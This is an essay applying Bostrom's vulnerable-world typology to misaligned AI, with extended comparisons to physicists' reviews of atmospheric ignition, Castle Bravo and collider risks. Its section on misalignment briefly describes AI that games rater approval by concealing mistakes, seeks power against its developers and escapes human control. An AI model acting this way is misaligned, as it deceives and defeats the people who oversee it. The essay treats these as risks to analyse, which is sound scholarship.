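# Is misaligned AI a Type-0 vulnerability? Testing whether careful developers could cause catastrophe by accident

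## What a Type-0 vulnerability is and how to test for one

A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk that, by default, devastates civilization by accident. The term comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on whether technological progress might at some point produce something that civilization cannot survive. Bostrom nicknames the category "surprising strangelets", after an imaginary physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. In his example, responsible scientists check the experiment about as carefully as scientists normally check such things and mistakenly conclude that it is worth doing.

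Some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals its developers never meant it to have. Whether that would be a Type-0 catastrophe depends on details of the definition. This matters because more checking before release might prevent honest mistakes by developers, but it would do much less to stop developers who already know of the danger and continue because a rival will otherwise get there first.

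### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white balls and some gray ones. It has not yet drawn a black one, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to wise technology policy.

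In the paper's opening counterfactual, Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finds that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. In the real world, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. But physicists could learn this only by doing the physics, as Bostrom stressed in a TED interview.

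The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, civilization will at some point gain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for today's world order, which has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even where more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act. There is also no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered badly for it.

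"Devastation" here means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 percent or less. An AI disaster could therefore count even if most people survived. Bostrom sets the bar below extinction because lesser disasters would already justify drastic preventive measures. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

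Besides Type-0 there are three other types of vulnerability:

- In a Type-1 vulnerability, some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and face incentives to use that ability, as two superpowers would if whichever launched its nuclear missiles first could expect to survive.
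- In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming.

### Misaligned AI

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adopts the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of AI alignment as the problem of building machines that faithfully try to do what we want them to do. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and the most worrying cases are those in which it also tends to gain power against their wishes. This can happen because developers train modern systems instead of programming their goals directly. They adjust a system repeatedly until its behavior scores well on some measure, but it can score well for reasons other than the ones they had in mind. For example, a system trained on the approval of human raters might end up aiming at approval itself,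 and so conceal its mistakes. A sufficiently intelligent machine might work out what people really want, but nothing guarantees that it would act accordingly. Misalignment is different from misuse, where the system does what its user wants and the user wants something terrible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes this distinction, and defines misalignment as divergence from the objectives or constraints that people intended for the system in use.

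Misalignment does little damage in a weak system without access to anything important. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system has, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and permissions to escape human control. In that state, either misalignment or a plain malfunction could trigger a catastrophe. Misaligned AI is a natural candidate for Type-0 because no one needs to intend that outcome, but the absence of ill will is only a small part of what Bostrom's definition requires.

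### What "inadvertent" means

Bostrom defines a Type-0 vulnerability as a technology with a hidden risk, whose discovery leads by default to "inadvertent civilizational devastation". Unlike the definitions of Types 1, 2a and 2b, this one doesn't refer to the semi-anarchic default condition. The omission makes sense because better policing or international governance could in principle prevent the damage in the other types, but if everyone concerned has sincerely concluded that a technology is worth using, a world government may well conclude the same. Bostrom comes close to admitting this in an endnote, where he allows that leaders with strong surveillance powers might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions of the Type-0 kind. So a pure Type-0 technology is a slightly odd fit for a hypothesis that says stronger governance could prevent the devastation.

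Bostrom gives the standard of care only in the notes. In note 26, he suggests thinking of Type-0 as the limiting case of Type-1. A Type-1 disaster requires some number of people with bad intentions, and the more destructive the technology, the fewer it requires. In the Type-0 case that number is zero, and the disaster is caused by "normally responsible actors" who go ahead after giving the technology "an ordinary amount of scrutiny". This standard requires only the care a decent laboratory or company would usually take, so a hazard can qualify even if an exceptional research program would have exposed it.

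The word "inadvertent" is harder to define, and Bostrom illustrates it with an example that does not quite work. During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program, considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954 the designers of another American bomb, Castle Bravo, badly underestimated its yield because they overlooked the contribution of one of its ingredients. Bostrom imagines a world in which the atmosphere was flammable and this was as easy to overlook as the 1954 error, so that life on Earth ends in 1945. He calls this scenario "Castle Bravissimo".

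Bostrom also imagines a version of the atomic bomb test that would not be purely an accident, because the developers know the risk beforehand. Suppose careful calculation had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 1 percent, and ten more years of study would have settled whether the test would do so. The project's leaders would presumably have thought it much better for humanity to wait. (In note 27, Bostrom asks why, if they should wait ten years, they shouldn't wait permanently.) But they would also have feared that Germany had its own bomb program and that Hitler might not stop for a 1 percent risk of destroying the world, so they might have decided to run the test.

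In that version the disaster is still an accident in the everyday sense, because nobody wants it. But it results largely from the strategic situation. Each side has a reason to gamble with everyone's lives, and neither would need to if they had an enforceable agreement. Bostrom therefore counts it as a Type-2a vulnerability in which the harm is a risk that one actor imposes on the rest of the world. The actors may even have misjudged the situation that drove them. Note 28 cites an account by Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, which suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, and that the possibility may have further dampened Hitler's enthusiasm for the bomb.

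To exclude such cases, Bostrom gives "inadvertent" a special sense in which the bad outcome has to come from bad luck and not from a failure to coordinate. In a true Type-0 case, the key actors would decide to use the technology even if they were adequately coordinated, because they would mistakenly believe that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Rational actors can make this mistake. Note 30 refers to work by the economist Charles Jones on how a rational planner would balance growth against safety when the innovations that bring growth may also shorten lives. A single planner with no rivals would still accept some risk for the sake of progress, and would occasionally accept a risk that was much larger than it looked.

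The strangelet scenario is a cleaner case. A high-energy physics experiment starts a self-sustaining process that turns ordinary matter into strange matter, destroying the planet. No enemy is about to run the same experiment first, and physicists could wait if they were worried. They go ahead because analysis puts the chance of disaster at a negligible level. Bostrom observes that if the disaster happened anyway, the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the analysis. It is much less likely that the analysis was correct and a very rare event occurred.

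Even this example involves coordination problems. In note 31 Bostrom remarks that the officials who fund particle accelerators may care more about intellectual curiosity, and less about safety or near-term benefits, than the taxpayers whose money they spend. Nations also compete for scientific prestige. Both problems could lead to more such experiments than the public would choose. Bostrom keeps the example because they confound it less than they confound "Castle Bravissimo". Whether a case is Type-0 or Type-2a therefore depends on how much of the disaster comes from error and how much from rivalry, and a real case will probably involve some of each.

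### Four tests

Bostrom's definition and its notes imply four conditions, and a technology has to meet all of them.

Devastation must be the default outcome, meaning that it follows from normal use of the technology unless someone takes exceptional precautions or has exceptional luck. Bostrom gives no number for Type-0, but elsewhere in the paper he writes of devastation that is "extremely likely" or comes about "almost certainly". In "Castle Bravissimo" the air will in fact burn, and the 1 percent only reflects the physicists' uncertainty about that. The test is harder to apply to AI than to a chain reaction, because "advanced AI" covers many systems from many developers, and one could be misaligned while the next is fine. Calling devastation the default for AI therefore has to be a claim about what usually happens when such systems are built by the usual methods.

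The decision-makers must also be unaware of the risk. A developer who expects a disaster and releases the system anyway has not caused it by accident. The legal term for this is recklessness, which means knowingly taking a risk.

A Type-0 hazard must also be one that developers would miss even if they took ordinary care and did the normal checks. This condition excludes negligence, which can occur even when the risk is hidden. If a company skips a standard safety test and releases a system that the test would have shown to be dangerous, the risk was hidden from the company, but the company was negligent because it should have known.

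A thought experiment in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) shows what such a hazard might be like. A planet has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface strewn with magnesium sand, each grain thinly coated in inert magnesium oxide. Its inhabitants know almost nothing of fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires. But given a little oxygen and an intense spark, the magnesium ignites through its coating and burns hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide. This releases more oxygen, and the blaze spreads across the sands. Nobody would think this plausible without knowing a great deal of chemistry. Nielsen offers the planet as an example of a "recipe for ruin", a simple procedure for immense destruction, which is closest to Bostrom's Type-1. That seems right if everyone on the planet knows the recipe. But the same fire is a Type-0 disaster if an inquisitive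 chemist produces the first big spark before anybody understands the sands, so the classification depends on what the inhabitants know as well as on the physical hazard.

If so, better foresight should shrink the category, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues for such foresight in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He objects that the urn makes invention look random. In his view, technologies build on one another in explicable steps, so researchers could map possible inventions, identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom partly agrees, allowing that the balls may have textures that give some clue to their color. The ordinary-care test depends on whether such mapping is normal practice. Developers are not negligent for missing a danger that only an unusually farsighted survey would have revealed. Once such surveys become routine, a danger they would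 reveal no longer passes the test.

The last condition is the coordination test. Keep the actors' beliefs as they are, take away the rivals, and ask whether they would still go ahead. It is easiest to state with a few symbols, which are not Bostrom's. Let *D* be the loss if civilization is devastated, *B* the benefit of using the technology now instead of waiting, and *q* the probability of devastation as the actors see it. Well-coordinated actors go ahead when

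*B* > *qD*.

In a Type-0 case this inequality holds, but the true probability *p* is close to 1, so *pD* is far larger than *B* and going ahead is a terrible mistake. The inequality fails in "Castle Bravissimo", where *q* is 1 percent. *D* is all life on Earth, and in a world without enemies, delaying the atomic bomb by ten years does little or no harm, so *qD* exceeds *B* and a coordinated humanity would wait. The physicists were motivated by the value to their own side of beating Germany, but that doesn't benefit the world as a whole once both sides can agree to stop.

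Because *D* is large, *q* must be small for the inequality to hold. If the benefit of going ahead now is worth a thousandth of the loss, coordinated actors will proceed only when they put the risk below one in a thousand. A developer who says the risk is 10 percent and proceeds either places enormous value on the benefits or is responding to something other than the benefits and harms to humanity.

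### How a publicly discussed danger can still be hidden

Misaligned AI can count as a hidden risk in Bostrom's sense even though thousands of pages on its dangers are in print and the heads of AI companies have talked about them. His definition requires that the costs turn out larger than the actors expected, by enough to devastate civilization. The actors can have heard of the danger, studied it and set it aside. Bostrom cannot mean that nobody had thought of the risk, because his own examples would not qualify. Edward Teller, one of the Manhattan Project's scientists, raised the worry about igniting the atmosphere in 1942, three years before the first test. Physicists had analyzed the strangelet scenario in print well before Bostrom adopted it as the cleaner example, and he co-wrote one of the papers on accelerator disasters that the article cites. In its summary of Bostrom's scheme, FBK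 Magazine's *The dark side of scientific progress* (2023) likewise describes a risk that is unknown "or not well understood".

So public discussion of AI risk does not by itself rule out a Type-0 vulnerability. People underestimate something before almost every disaster, though, so this reading could count too many disasters as Type-0 without two limits. First, the actors who decide whether to go ahead must themselves rate the risk low enough that they would go ahead even without competitors. Second, they must take ordinary care, which includes looking into credible published warnings. A developer who ignores such a warning is negligent, but one who investigates, runs the usual tests and still misses the danger can be a Type-0 case.

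Critch and Russell (2023) draw a similar line in *TASRA*, using a decision tree for large-scale harm from AI. The tree sorts cases by whether a unified group is accountable for the technology, whether its creators expected a major impact on society, whether they expected a substantial risk to society, and whether they intended harm. If the creators expected a big impact but no substantial risk, the harm is "worse than expected". If they foresaw the risk and let it happen as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence, it is "willful indifference". Harm that is "worse than expected" could be Type-0, and so could harm in a separate category for AI that nobody expected to matter much, such as a research prototype that leaks from a lab. Willful indifference could not. However, the tree has no branch for coordination, so a developer who sees the danger but keeps racing out of fear of a rival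 is classed as willfully indifferent, the same as one who does not care. On Bostrom's definitions, the racing developer is a Type-2a case.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) includes a closer match to Type-0. It lists ways humanity might come to deploy AI that it cannot survive, and one of them is "unrecognized misalignment", which is listed separately from voluntary deployment and from development in which no single team was primarily responsible. This entry still lacks the condition about coordination, so a team could fail to recognize misalignment because the problem was subtle or because it was in too much of a hurry to look.

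### Where Bostrom places AI

In note 29, Bostrom writes that a real-world version of the Type-2a problem in "Castle Bravissimo" could arise in a race to develop machine superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). In unfavorable circumstances, a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. The body of the paper also lists AI among the technologies that might one day give states strong incentives to use them destructively, which is also a Type-2a risk. In the interview on Amara, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever a human mind can) appears in a list of things that might make mass destruction easy, which is a Type-1 risk. Bostrom does not present AI as a Type-0 risk in any of these places.

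Most others have argued along the same lines. FBK Magazine uses artificial general intelligence to illustrate the accidental type, but calls the example "flawed" because economic and strategic pressure could lead companies and countries to relax their safety measures, so the problem is again bad incentives. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see three dangers in a race between the United States and China: being overtaken, starting a war, and losing control of systems far more intelligent than people. They expect a race to weaken safety practices and their regulation. This is a Type-2a argument by Bostrom's definitions, although they add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Nielsen (2025) comes closest to a Type-1 argument, holding that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence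 would confer and the ease with which people could then create dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI goes rogue.

Nobody seems to have published a sustained case for classifying misaligned AI as a Type-0 vulnerability, so a verdict either way has to come from applying the definition. In note 29, Bostrom describes a developer who launches an AI "before it is safe" and apparently knows it, since otherwise there would be no dilemma. The note does not cover a developer who has tested a system and mistakenly believes it to be safe, so it does not settle the question. The existence of a race does not settle it either. Two companies can be racing while each sincerely thinks its system is harmless, and if both would have released on the same beliefs without the other, rivalry did not cause the disaster.

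The hardest case to classify is one in which competition causes the developer's ignorance. Suppose a company, afraid of being second, tests for one month instead of twelve, finds nothing and releases in good faith. Given what it believes at that point, it would have released even without a rival, so the case passes the coordination test as stated above. But without a rival it would have tested for longer and might have reached a different conclusion. If twelve months is normal in the field, the company did not take ordinary care and the case is not Type-0. If competition has pushed the whole field down to one month, "ordinary" could mean either what developers do or what responsible developers would do. Bostrom's phrase "normally responsible" favors the second reading, and so does the purpose of the category, which is to pick out disasters caused by error rather than rivalry.

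The table restates the four tests for the case of AI.

| Test | What would pass | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Default outcome | Building and using advanced AI by the usual methods devastates civilization unless someone takes exceptional precautions | Most such systems turn out safe, or their failures stay well below the threshold for devastation |
| Hidden risk | The developers who decide on release put the danger far below its true level, even if others have warned of it | The developers think the danger substantial and release anyway |
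| Ordinary care | The checks that responsible developers normally make do not reveal the failure | Normal checks would have revealed it, and the developer skipped them or ignored the results |
| Coordination | On the same beliefs and with no rival to fear, the developers would still release | The developers would have waited, and released only because a competitor might get there first |

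## How physicists judged the risk of accidental catastrophe

Physicists have had to ask several times whether an experiment might destroy the world. Bostrom's examples draw on three real episodes: the fear of igniting the atmosphere, the Castle Bravo test and the safety reviews of particle colliders. None of them devastated civilization, so none is a Type-0 case, but they give some idea of which dangers capable people catch when they check carefully and which they miss.

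### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen. At high enough temperatures, nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion and fuse, which releases energy. If this energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nitrogen fuse, the reaction might spread around the planet. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the group also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapor. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to take a train east to discuss the matter with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory.

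Fusion can spread through the air only if it supplies energy to a volume of hot air faster than radiation removes it. The radiation comes from electrons in the hot gas, which give off X-rays as they pass near nuclei. Cold air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes instead of heating the next layer.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a classified report, LA-602, in August 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists made deliberately pessimistic assumptions. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that each nucleus was a target as large as its physical size and that every hit led to fusion. They also assumed that each reaction released 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), the yield of the most energetic outcome they thought likely, in which two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus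 and a helium nucleus.

Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It was very large at low temperatures and fell to about 1.6 at slightly over 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. No bomb could bring the air anywhere near that temperature. Bethe (1946), writing for the public, estimated the temperature of the air around an atomic bomb at about a million degrees. A bomb would also have to heat a ball of air about 57 meters in radius, because the energetic particles would escape a smaller one before passing on their energy.

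Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less certain in their conclusion. They allowed that the atmosphere might burn in a more complicated way that they had not modeled. They also thought that a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might still contaminate the air badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) points to their last sentence, which calls for further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

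In the early 1950s, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, later recalled that for security reasons nobody directly told the team why the measurements were wanted. They showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1979, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as seawater contains, plus a bomb of 20 million megatons.

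Bethe's article adds separate evidence from stars. The elements in air and water are also abundant in stars, whose centers are at about 20 million degrees. If those elements reacted violently at any temperature up to that, they would have done so in the stars long ago. Bethe admitted that astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars are themselves theoretical, so he used this argument only to support the calculation.

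### What the physicists knew before the test

LA-602 dates from thirteen months after the first atomic test, Trinity, which took place in July 1945. If the physicists did the calculation only then, they risked the planet and learned afterwards that the test had been safe. Jason Matheny told the story this way when he was director of CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. He said that physicists showed only after Trinity why ignition was impossible, and that by one account Enrico Fermi had put the chance as high as 10 percent. Häggström wrongly places the report before Trinity, and describes the project as going ahead with the test despite the report's inconclusive ending.

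Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he had looked at the problem in 1942 and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". Konopinski then did a much better calculation at Los Alamos, and Bethe insisted that the matter was absolutely clear before the test. By his account, Fermi never believed in the danger and took bets on it only to relieve the tension, which makes a serious estimate of 10 percent hard to believe.

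The laboratory's official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), supports Bethe. It places the "most careful attention" to the problem in the early period of the project. It reports that the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60 at 3 MeV, a temperature 100 times what physicists had calculated for the start of a deuterium reaction. But Hawkins wrote this volume in 1946 and 1947, so some of the numbers may come from LA-602 or work close to it. There are also references to an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, which would settle much of the question if it became available.

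The physicists very probably had a calculation before Trinity, but no measurements. Wiescher and Langanke conclude that without data on the reaction rates, nobody could call ignition impossible. Bethe has a good reply, which is that a physicist who assumes practically every collision leads to fusion, and still finds that the reaction dies, does not need to know the true rate. The missing data would matter mainly if this assumption were not really the worst case, or if the model left out something important. Teller seems to have felt some of this doubt. He told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be for a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts. He was arguing for the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a motive to make the earlier risk look larger.

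### Compton's three in a million

The most famous figure, three in a million, comes from an article that the novelist Pearl S. Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account that Compton would not have proceeded if calculation had shown the chance of vaporizing the Earth to be more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was "slightly less". Three in a million was therefore a limit that Compton set, and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also presents it as a condition for going ahead.

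Later writers have treated the limit as an estimate. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a bomb could still ignite the planet, and cited three in a million as the probability. Horgan's addendum gives the calculated figure as slightly less than "one in three million", which is about a ninth of Buck's figure and looks like a slip. The number has also inspired a proposed "Compton constant" for AI, which underlies the calls covered in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

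Bethe thought there had never been any such probability. He replied to Dudley that ignition was "simply impossible", and wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In the 1991 interview he added that Compton had not seen the calculations, so Compton remained afraid. LA-602 compares rates of energy gain and loss without calculating a probability, so it does not yield a figure of three in a million either. But Bethe had been less definite soon after the war, when, as Time reported, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

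It matters who was right, because the coordination test depends on what the decision-makers believed. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a real chance of three in a million would have meant an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives, before counting future generations. Well-coordinated governments might have funded more experiments to avoid that risk. If the physicists thought ignition was impossible, they had no risk to weigh, and their decision can be explained without a rival. According to Buck's article, Compton also said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which is the opposite of the reasoning in Bostrom's Type-2a version. Germany had also already surrendered by the time of the Trinity test.

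### Castle Bravo

Less than eight years after LA-602, bomb designers made the kind of mistake that it had raised as a concern on its last page. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the bomb yielded 15.

The bomb contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a lot of energy. The designers counted on this reaction and expected the lithium-7 to do nothing. But under the bomb's fast neutrons, the lithium-7 also produced tritium, much faster than they had thought possible. The extra tritium contributed most of the energy of the explosion. Fallout spread over parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the crew. Nielsen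 writes in *Which Future?* (2026) that the test exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, and that the death toll is still disputed.

These were first-rate physicists working in a mature science, who understood the underlying physics and knew the stakes were high. They went wrong because they left one reaction out of their model, and more careful arithmetic would not have revealed the omission. Nielsen compares the two cases and is glad that the physicists were wrong about the lithium rather than the nitrogen.

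According to Wiescher and Langanke, the nitrogen calculation by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also omitted a reaction, in which neutrons from the bomb turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. Bomb tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the air by the 1960s. The reaction did not help the atmosphere burn, but that was luck, because the physicists' list of reactions was incomplete in much the same way as the list for Castle Bravo. The large safety margin protected the nitrogen result. Castle Bravo's yield was off by a factor of about 2.5, and an error of that size would have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6 but made little difference to one of 60.

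Bethe recalled that in 1942 the Berkeley group thought it might be very easy to ignite liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb, and later found it very difficult. The error was in the safe direction, since they had overestimated how easily fusion would start, but it is another sign that their early confidence about fusion was not always well founded.

### Strangelets and the cosmic-ray argument

Particle colliders raised a harder problem, because the feared process involved a kind of matter that nobody had seen. This strange matter would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. Some physicists have suggested that strange matter might be more stable than ordinary matter, and that a collider might make small clumps of it, called strangelets. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei, convert them into more strange matter, and grow. If it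 interacted readily enough with ordinary matter, it would eventually convert the whole Earth.

The worry became public before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York switched on its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in 2000. Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza and colleagues reviewed the disaster scenarios for the laboratory in a paper published that year. Theory alone could not settle the question, because models' predictions of the stability and charge of strange matter varied widely. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how physicists instead looked for a natural experiment.

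Physicists looked for evidence in cosmic rays, high-energy particles that have been striking the Moon, the Earth's atmosphere and other bodies for billions of years. Many of these collisions are far more energetic than any a collider can produce. If such collisions created strangelets that could consume a planet, the Moon and many of the stars should be gone. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used this argument in 1983 against a different fear, that a collider might trigger the collapse of the vacuum.

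However, cosmic rays hitting the Moon do not quite reproduce what happens in a collider. Any strangelet they make will be moving very fast and may pass straight through the Moon without interacting, whereas two beams that collide head-on can leave debris nearly at rest, with plenty of time to react. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and a co-author therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Strangelets from those collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up inside newly forming stars and make them explode. The observed number of supernovae limits how often this can happen, and from that limit they put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of running RHIC.

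This argument has around 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk the argument was supposed to establish.

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case. The Earth's survival is not straightforward evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. Even if natural collisions destroyed most planets early, observers on the few that survived would see the same unbroken record as people on Earth do. Tegmark and Bostrom addressed this problem by considering when planets form. If planets were usually destroyed early, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, but the Earth formed fairly late. With this correction, and relying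 partly on the analysis by Jaffe and colleagues, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

By then RHIC had been running for five years on a flawed safety argument that experts had examined and accepted. But the corrected estimate was about two thousand times lower than the limit of 2 in a billion. A mistake in a safety argument does not mean that the experiment is dangerous, and RHIC seems to have been even safer than the physicists thought.

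### When the safety argument might be wrong

Ord and colleagues developed a way to include such mistakes in an estimate of risk. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. When a physicist calculates a tiny probability of catastrophe, the result is *P*(*X*|*A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. People who have to decide whether to switch on a machine need *P*(*X*), the overall probability of catastrophe, which also accounts for the chance that the argument is unsound.

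The argument is either sound or not, so there are two separate ways for the disaster to happen. The probability that the argument is sound and the disaster happens anyway is *P*(*X*|*A*) times *P*(*A*). The probability that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is *P*(*X*|not *A*) times *P*(not *A*). Adding the two gives

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*)*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*)*P*(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks excellent, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, we still think a catastrophe very unlikely, say one in a thousand again. Then

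*P*(*X*) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times higher than the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Bostrom's remark that a strangelet disaster would probably mean a flawed analysis follows from the same arithmetic.

A smaller probability in the report would barely change the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, the European laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), once spoke of the chance of a black-hole disaster there as less than 10⁻⁴⁰. In the example above, replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ would still leave a risk of one in a million. Lowering it further would require a more reliable argument or reasons to think that a flaw in the argument would be harmless.

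To gauge how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. That estimate comes from biomedical research, and the rate in physics may be lower. But authors can also make serious mistakes that never lead to a retraction. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription.

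An argument can fail in three ways. The calculation can contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The model can leave out something that matters, as the model of Castle Bravo did. Or the background theory can be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay supplies additional heat. Checking the arithmetic protects against only the first kind of failure.

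The weak point of the method is *P*(*X*|not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that hardly anybody knows what value to give it. For the LHC, they calculate how low it would have to be. If we accept at most 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people, the chance that the argument is flawed and disaster follows must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such safety arguments contained a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15 percent. They think it overly bold to assume this without an argument, and conclude that the LHC's safety report should not be the last word. A physicist could reply that the chance is surely far below 0.15 percent, since most ways for the argument to be wrong would leave the Earth safe. That seems plausible and fits the RHIC episode, but the safety report did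 not argue for it.

Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that not dropping it is just as likely to end the world, so the two remote possibilities cancel. A collider is different because physicists have described a specific way in which it might cause a disaster.

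Adding independent arguments reduces the risk of error much more than refining a single argument does. In their 2008 study of black holes at the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three. First, several theories imply that small black holes would evaporate almost at once. Second, if they did not, those made by cosmic rays would probably keep an electric charge and get stuck inside the Earth or other bodies, so the survival of those bodies is evidence that such black holes are harmless. Third, if black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 percent chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The arguments share some physics, so the real figure is probably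 higher.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers have no equivalent of the energy budget in LA-602. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew which quantity they were unsure of, so they could set it to a pessimistic value and show that the reaction would still die out. Nobody knows how to do this for an AI system's goals, because no settled theory relates how developers train a system to what it will try to do once it is much more capable. Häggström writes that there are no reliable estimates of the probability that releasing a new AI model will cause a catastrophe.

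The estimates people do give are mostly expert judgment. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using them, arguing that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and that decision-makers must use whatever rough probabilities they have. It also notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This makes AI unlike the cases involving pencils and 10⁻⁴⁰, but it also makes the formula less useful, because a small chance of error in the argument hardly changes an estimated risk that is already 10 percent.

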